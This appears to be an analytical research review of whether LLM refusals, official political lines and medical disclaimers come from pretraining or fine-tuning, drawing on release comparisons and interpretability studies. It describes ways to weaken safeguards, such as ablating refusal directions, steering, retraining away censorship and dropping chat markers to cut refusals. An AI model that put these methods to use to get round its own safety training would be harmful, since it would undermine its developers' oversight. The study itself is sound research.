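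CTGT also found that OpenRouter, an American service that gives access to many developers' models, blocked some of its test prompts, so CTGT ran the weights on its own machines. Counting those blocks as the model's refusals would have wrongly attributed them to DeepSeek's training. Because CTGT ran the weights itself, DeepSeek's filter did not cause the 45-point gap either.

A student model can pick up some phrases even when the training answers do not seem to teach them. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, OLMo 3 named OpenAI as its employer in 7 of 8 samples after training on answers from GPT-4o, and named Anthropic in 7 of 8 after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and two other teacher models had little such effect. According to cgorlla, earlier research suggests that such hidden transfer requires teacher and student to start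 from the same initial weights. OLMo and GPT-4o come from different developers, so shared initial weights can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps OLMo had already learned from web text to associate a certain style of answer with OpenAI.

If a distilled Llama model names DeepSeek, and Llama did not do so before, the distillation examples probably taught it to. The inherited phrase is little evidence of how the teacher learned it, because a teacher passes on whatever it writes, whether it learned it in pretraining or in fine-tuning. A phrase the student lacks doesn't reveal the teacher's history either. A set of finance answers could leave out one of R1's habits whether R1 had learned it in pretraining or DeepSeek had taught it later. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* proposes a method for tracing the parts of a distilled model's reasoning, which might identify inherited phrases more precisely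 but wouldn't trace the teacher's own training.

### Why removal does not identify the source

Further fine-tuning removed the official line from R1-1776, Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1, but that doesn't prove DeepSeek's own fine-tuning had put it there. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts in several languages. Naseh and colleagues gave R1-1776 their 10,030 questions and found none of R1's evasion patterns, though Rager and colleagues saw refusals return in a compressed copy.

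Fine-tuning changes a model's habits wherever they came from. In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning in Chinese weakened a slant that came from pretraining. So when fine-tuning removes a habit, that doesn't prove the habit came from fine-tuning.

Suppose that targeted retraining removes 95 of every 100 official-line habits that came from fine-tuning and 85 of every 100 that came from pretraining. A successful removal then favours fine-tuning by a likelihood ratio of only 95 to 85, or about 1.1, which raises the probability of fine-tuning from 50 to 53 per cent. The figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever retraining usually removes both kinds of habit.

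Less specific training may also weaken an official line. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often state falsehoods about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. A related post, *Censored LLMs as a natural testbed for secret knowledge*, lists fine-tuning for honesty as one technique for making such models more truthful. This fine-tuning could remove a falsehood whether the developer trained the model to state it or the model learned it from censored text.

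Perplexity's retraining used tens of thousands of prompts aimed directly at the restricted topics, probably enough to override a habit learned in either stage. So it also doesn't show how well the habit survives unrelated training, which is the kind of evidence that distinguished SafeLM from an ordinary model.

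## How disclaimers and official answers change between releases

Developers update their models every few months, and some updates allow a comparison that outsiders couldn't arrange themselves. Two releases built on the same base model share the same pretraining. If the newer one gives official answers that the older one didn't, and the tester kept the prompt, the service's filters and the method the same, the change must come from fine-tuning.

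Comparing two releases explains only what changed between them. If the older release repeats the official line on 70 questions out of 100 and the newer one on 98, new fine-tuning accounts for the extra 28. The original 70 could still come from the base model, and both releases could have learned the official sentences in pretraining.

When a developer also replaces the base model, new pretraining text could have caused the change. Similar fine-tuning can produce different habits in different base models, as the stock-refusal rates in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment showed.

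According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the V4-Flash version released on 31 July 2026 kept the preview's architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, has a new architecture, which almost certainly means a new base model. DeepSeek then retired V4-Flash and temporarily redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash. A researcher who ran the same script in August and in late September would then have compared two different base models under one name.

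### From R1 to R1-0528

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, on 28 May. Alex Colville of the China Media Project compared the two. When asked to list China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, R1 gave a detailed answer that leaned slightly towards the official view. R1-0528 called China's claims there "well grounded in history and jurisprudence" and praised the country's peaceful approach. Other answers contained slogans such as "Tibet is an inalienable part of China".

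Colville also used data from SpeechMap, a non-profit project that put 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several models in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model classified each answer as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 26 of the 50 questions, R1 to 15, and R1's update, R1-0528, to one. Most of R1-0528's answers were evasive, a category that included slogans, so a count of refusals would have missed most of the change.

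Whether fine-tuning caused this change depends on whether the base model also changed. DeepSeek's English release note (2025) doesn't mention the base model. According to the company's fuller announcement, as reported in Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025), R1-0528 still used the V3 base model of December 2024, and DeepSeek had put more computing power into post-training. ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform, also says that R1 and R1-0528 have the same base model and that only the post-training method changed. Both accounts probably repeat DeepSeek's own statement, so they count as one piece of evidence, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to misstate this.

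A system prompt is an unlikely cause, because the one that ModelScope prints for DeepSeek's app contains only the model's name, its maker and the date. The app's filter is also a poor explanation, because it doesn't generate paragraphs like those about the South China Sea. Zhitong Finance reports that DeepSeek had also tuned the model's style for essays and fiction. That could change some phrasing, but it would not obviously make the model stop answering political questions in one language.

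In English, R1-0528 was relatively open, slightly more so than R1. It answered a question about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University in detail in English, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. A difference between languages can suggest that a slant came from pretraining, as Waight and colleagues argued for American models. Here the difference grew while the base model stayed the same, so fine-tuning can also produce such a gap.

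The motive for the change is less certain than the stage at which DeepSeek introduced it. The China Media Project connects the change to DeepSeek's success. The company's chief executive met China's premier in January and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its model. This explanation fits the timing, and the slogans make an accident less likely. However, no document shows that an official asked for the change. The Harvard answer looks like a side effect, since a detailed answer about an American university would pose little political risk to DeepSeek.

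The China Media Project cites V3-0324, a March update of V3, as another step towards control because it was more evasive than the original. DeepSeek says it aligned V3-0324 with R1's writing style in Chinese. If it did this by training on R1's answers, the update could have picked up some evasions unintentionally.

A later US government test of DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, also found a gap between languages, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The model's answers matched misleading Communist Party talking points 12 per cent of the time in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. An answer can evade a question without repeating a false claim, so these rates don't mean that DeepSeek had relaxed its restrictions since May.

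### The decline of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) report that disclaimers appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers to medical questions from models released in 2022, but in 0.97 per cent of answers from those released in 2025.

The researchers collected 500 questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked every model each question three times through the developers' APIs. They then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional, and checked the results by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

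The years are the models' release years, so a change in the questions or the testing method can't explain the trend. The choice of models can explain part of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and the reported trend line is based on four yearly averages. The nine models from 2024 averaged 7.5 per cent, but that includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at 57.2 per cent. If each model counts equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3 per cent, so most of the decline had happened by 2024.

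Comparing models from the same developer avoids this problem, and the rates still fall.

| Developer | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% |

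Sharma and colleagues also tested mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful, because averaging that year's four models equally gives about 10 per cent. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still gave disclaimers for 26.9 per cent of mammograms, 68.8 per cent of X-rays and 26.0 per cent of skin images.

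The closest parallel to R1 and its update is GPT-4o, which gave disclaimers for 11.7 per cent of mammograms in its May 2024 version, 1.7 per cent in August and none in November. The three versions probably shared a base model, since they were released under one name within six months, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If they did, fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the drop.

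Most of the other comparisons involve new base models, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to particular changes. Pretraining text is an unlikely cause, since newer web collections contain more chatbot disclaimers, which should push the rate up. System prompts from the companies' apps are also unlikely, because the researchers used the APIs. Greater ability is harder to rule out, because models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers across all the images (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models are also more accurate, so this correlation could appear even if developers had trained the disclaimers away for unrelated reasons.

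Models may also have replaced disclaimers with advice to see a doctor. Under the rule that Sharma and colleagues used, a model that switched from "I am not a doctor" to "please see your doctor" would count as having dropped its disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both kinds of statement and found at least one in 99 per cent of answers.

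Studies of newer models have not settled whether the decline continued. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* put 25 written questions about back pain to ten models. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included a health disclaimer in every answer. On five more questions with images, ChatGPT 5 and Claude included none. The test was small, used different questions from those used to measure the decline, and may have defined disclaimers differently, so it can't show that disclaimers returned after early 2025.

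Disclaimer rates can vary as much within a single model as between generations. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, although it also required an explicit statement that the model could not give formal medical advice. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, changing the prompt style raised the share of GPT-4o's answers with cautionary statements from 1.3 per cent to around 70 per cent. A trend across releases is therefore informative only if researchers asked every release the same questions in the same way.

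Chatbot apps can also change without an announced release. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals to recommend a remedy clustered on certain dates and in certain chatbots, whatever the complaint. The researchers attribute this to changes in the chatbots' algorithms. A company could have retrained its model, but it could equally have edited a system prompt or adjusted a filter.

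### Answers about the model's own nature

Developers can easily change statements such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings" between releases. ModelScope gives a recipe for changing the name and maker in a small DeepSeek model's self-description. The training uses 600 examples of the new self-description and 1,800 general examples, which preserve the model's other abilities, and takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. A changed self-description therefore doesn't suggest a new base model. A developer can also change it without training, through the system prompt, which already supplies the name and maker in DeepSeek's app.

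Anthropic's publications show that what it wanted Claude to say has changed. Its first constitution for Claude, from May 2023, was a list of principles that an AI model used to choose between answers during training. One principle favoured the answer least likely to imply that the model had feelings or opinions, and another favoured answers that did not give the impression of medical authority. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously trained models to say they were not sentient or to avoid the question, and said it had trained Claude 3 to treat the question as uncertain instead. The constitution of January 2026 also leaves the question open, and it warns against needless caveats.

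A change in disclaimers or official answers between releases is much better evidence of fine-tuning than the wording alone. If an early Claude model denied having feelings and a later one called the matter uncertain, both answers would match what Anthropic says it trained the models to do at the time. Claude's medical disclaimers also became less common, which fits the shift from Anthropic's 2023 principle to its 2026 warning, although most of the decline came before Anthropic published the warning.

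A model may not follow its developer's written rules. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public document on how its models should behave, said that a model should not confidently claim to be conscious or not conscious. That June, Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, acknowledged in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025) that the company's models often just answered "no" when asked if they were conscious. An observer who took this flat denial for company policy would have been wrong. The denial may have been left over from earlier fine-tuning or learned from older chatbots' answers in the training data.

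When a developer publishes a rule for how its model should answer, it becomes more likely that the model was trained on that rule. But an answer that matches the rule adds little evidence if models without the rule often give the same answer. For example, a model could say that machine consciousness is an open question because it has read the many philosophers who say so. A run of unusual words from the developer's own document would be stronger evidence that the model was trained on it, as when Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced its constitution.

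The *Model Spec* also asks for short disclaimers and, where appropriate, a suggestion to consult a professional. A model that followed this rule could drop "I am an AI, not a doctor" but keep the referral, and the disclaimer rate measured by Sharma and colleagues would fall steeply. GPT-4.5's rate of zero is consistent with this behavior, but also with giving no warning of any kind when none is needed.

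System prompts can also shape a model's official answers. In 2025 the published prompt for Anthropic's Claude 4 apps included an instruction to treat questions about the model's own consciousness as open. An answer to that effect in the app could therefore come from the prompt, from training or from both. Asking the question through the API without the prompt would rule out the prompt as a source, but not imitation of another chatbot, as when OLMo 3 named OpenAI as its employer.

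## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether two differently worded refusals have the same cause, or whether fine-tuning created that cause or strengthened something the base model already had. If they have the model's weights, they can look for evidence on both questions in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of these numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

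If the activations differ consistently between requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer, the difference defines a direction in that space:

refusal direction = average activation on requests to refuse − average activation on requests to answer

In steering, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it writes, which usually makes it refuse more. The model usually refuses less when they subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction. These tests show whether the direction affects behaviour or is merely correlated with it.

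A direction is an average, so it may combine several things. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. They label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

### One tendency to refuse, several styles

According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), one direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for other kinds of refusal, using 11 sets of requests and chat versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Six sets concerned harm, policy or professional advice. Two asked for things the model cannot do or treated it as a person, two contained requests that were incomplete or had no definite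 answer, and one came from a test for mistaken refusals.

The direction for each set came from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions for different sets was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so chance in sampling does not explain the lower similarity between sets.

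Steering with any of the 11 directions nevertheless made Gemma refuse almost everything. The table shows five of these directions. The first two columns of figures come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, half of which Gemma had refused before steering. For the last column, a language model sorted Gemma's answers under steering to 25 harmful requests per direction.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Most common style of refusal |
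|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Not understanding (76%) |
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| General safety | 100% | 100% | Harm or ethics (100%) |
| Mistaken refusals | 98% | 100% | Harm or ethics (60%) |

Joad and colleagues give examples of the difference in style. When they used the direction from incomplete requests, the model answered a harmful question by saying it didn't understand. The direction from professional advice led it to call the request illegal and add that it was not a lawyer.

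The decision to refuse and the style of the refusal can therefore vary separately. LLaMA 1's blunt statements of inability and a chat model's moral explanations might come from much the same tendency to decline. Similarly, a new refusal template in a later release does not necessarily mean that the model declines different requests.

The separation was less clear in the other two models. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced mostly harm-based refusals in Qwen, and harm-based refusals were also the most common kind in Llama. The direction from incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rate at about half. Gemma's rates were also nearly identical partly because they were close to the maximum. At a weaker setting, Gemma refused between 38 and 82 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the direction.

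Experiments that remove directions suggest that refusals of different kinds of request only partly share a cause. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions was enough to produce refusals, but removing any one of them stopped at most 14.1 per cent of refusals across all the kinds of request. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 81.1 per cent.

Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions had in common by listing, for each set, the 1,000 features in Gemma that best separated refused requests from answered ones. At each of the three layers they examined, close to 900 of the dictionary's 16,384 features appeared on all 11 lists. Roughly 300 more appeared on only some lists, including some tied to particular styles, such as short statements of confusion or repeated legal disclaimers. Most sets drew on the same pool of harmless requests, which may have increased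 the overlap.

A direction calculated this way may also reflect the harm in a request more than the refusal itself. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that a model had refused with ones it had answered, and the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the main direction.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by measuring activations at two points. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. After the hidden markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

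A steering experiment supported the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. The researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to make the model answer "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No", as if the model were declining rather than judging the request. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also barely changed their internal recognition of harm.

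Refusals depended partly on the closing markers. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the share of harmful requests that drew a recognised refusal phrase fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2, from 96.0 to 58.9 in Llama 3 and from 98.0 to 81.3 in Qwen2.

If a refusal disappears when the chat-format markers are removed, fine-tuning probably taught the model to give it after them. Developers design these markers for their own chat formats, and ordinary web text rarely contains them. A model therefore learns what usually follows them mainly from fine-tuning examples, in which the reply starts immediately after the markers.

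However, the model could already have tended to refuse before fine-tuning, which then made the markers a new cue for refusing. Pythia, a base model, refused far more often when its prompt introduced a polite AI assistant, and the markers may have the same effect in a chat model. Without them, a model may also continue the user's message instead of replying, which would count as a failure to refuse if refusals are measured by counting phrases. Comparing the drop in refusals with any drop in ordinary helpful answers would show how much of it was specific to refusals.

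Most refusals still occurred, about 61 per cent in Llama 3 and more than 80 per cent in the other two models. By contrast, when Šekrst left the markers out, OLMo 2 described itself as an AI less than a sixth as often as usual. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that a disclaimer's wording can depend more on the chat format than refusal does.

### Before and after fine-tuning

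Comparing a base model with its chat version is the most direct way to tell whether fine-tuning created a tendency or strengthened an existing one. The first results seem to conflict. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that base models' activations line up with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, much as the chat model's do. It concludes that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated a separate direction for each version. They found that the two directions differed and that the base model's had only a limited effect in the chat model.

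Both results are possible if a base model recognises harmful requests but uses that recognition less, or differently, when it answers. Fine-tuning would then change how the model responds to requests it could already recognise as harmful.

Du and colleagues also show that some parts of a model change little during fine-tuning. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed very similar. Maps of where Llama 3.1 stored facts before and after fine-tuning had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. This agrees with the token-by-token comparison by Lin and colleagues.

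The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on plain examples, training on examples with reasoning, and ORPO each produced a direction different from the base model's and from the other two. The directions from plain examples and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning examples. This held for all three base models, although the ORPO training set was not identical to the others.

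A direction that has moved shows that fine-tuning changed a refusal, but the base model may already have refused. In the same experiment, the base version of Gemma gave stock refusals to 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests with alarming wording, compared with 36.0 per cent after training on plain examples, so fine-tuning created almost all of that habit. In Qwen3 the rate rose from 17.2 to 62.4 per cent, so fine-tuning strengthened a habit the base model already had.

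### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject can leave a trace that identifies the subject even when the model is processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as treating false claims about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of that difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled its training data. For example, a model trained on the false baking claims responded to a request for a joke with text about baking methods.

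The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad aim for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the internal measurements managed 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

In principle, the same comparison could show whether a company had fine-tuned a model heavily on questions about Taiwan. A clear trace of Taiwan would be strong evidence of narrow training, but it would not show whether the model was trained on example answers, because 20 of the 33 models had learned from documents instead.

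If the comparison found no trace, that would be only weak evidence that no such training took place. Minder and colleagues found minimal or no traces of ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects. Adding web text to the narrow training data also weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or below, and a 2 is roughly the grade for naming only the general subject. A developer who mixed a few hundred political refusals into millions of ordinary examples would probably leave no trace that this method could detect.

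### Comparing developers' models

Many developers don't release the base model, so researchers also compare finished models from different companies. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how easily the measurements used in such comparisons can mislead. Frank trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate 24 questions sensitive in China from 24 matched questions. The probes were 100 per cent accurate in all nine models tested.

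In Qwen3-8B, however, probes that separated food from technology also scored 100 per cent, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples, each represented by about 4,000 numbers, a classifier can separate almost any two groups.

A better test is to train the probe on five political subjects and try it on a sixth. In eight models, accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8 and 100 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, one of the eight, scored 99.0 per cent, so recognising that a question is politically sensitive is not a sign of censorship.

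Frank then removed the political direction from four models. Three of them gave accurate answers, while the fourth often named the wrong historical events. This suggests that most of these models still contain the facts that their official answers leave out. But as with retraining, removing the official answers this way doesn't show at which stage of training the models learned to give them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models without choosing a subject beforehand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. They reserved some entries for each model, shared the rest, and trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching activations, drawn equally from web text and chatbot conversations.

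Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with a Llama chat model found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. The same feature could therefore control both answers that a reader would call refusals and answers that a reader would call an official line. Steering Llama with the feature had almost no effect.

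The broad party feature appeared in every run, but narrower ones, such as a feature for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only some. Most features that the method assigned to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates to test.

They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature for calling itself ChatGPT and another for refusing on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

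The DeepSeek model also had a party feature, but this is not independent confirmation. The model is distilled and built on Qwen3-8B, so both models could have inherited the feature from the same pretraining. DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have each produced it through their separate fine-tuning.

A feature found in only one developer's model can come from that developer's pretraining data. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. Meta had no obvious reason to train that in, so American web text is a more likely source. Chinese web text could likewise have given Qwen its Chinese Communist Party feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say where any of the features came from.

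The natural next test would be to look for the party feature in Qwen3's base model. If the feature were already there and had a similar effect on answers, fine-tuning could not have created it. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can isolate features poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.
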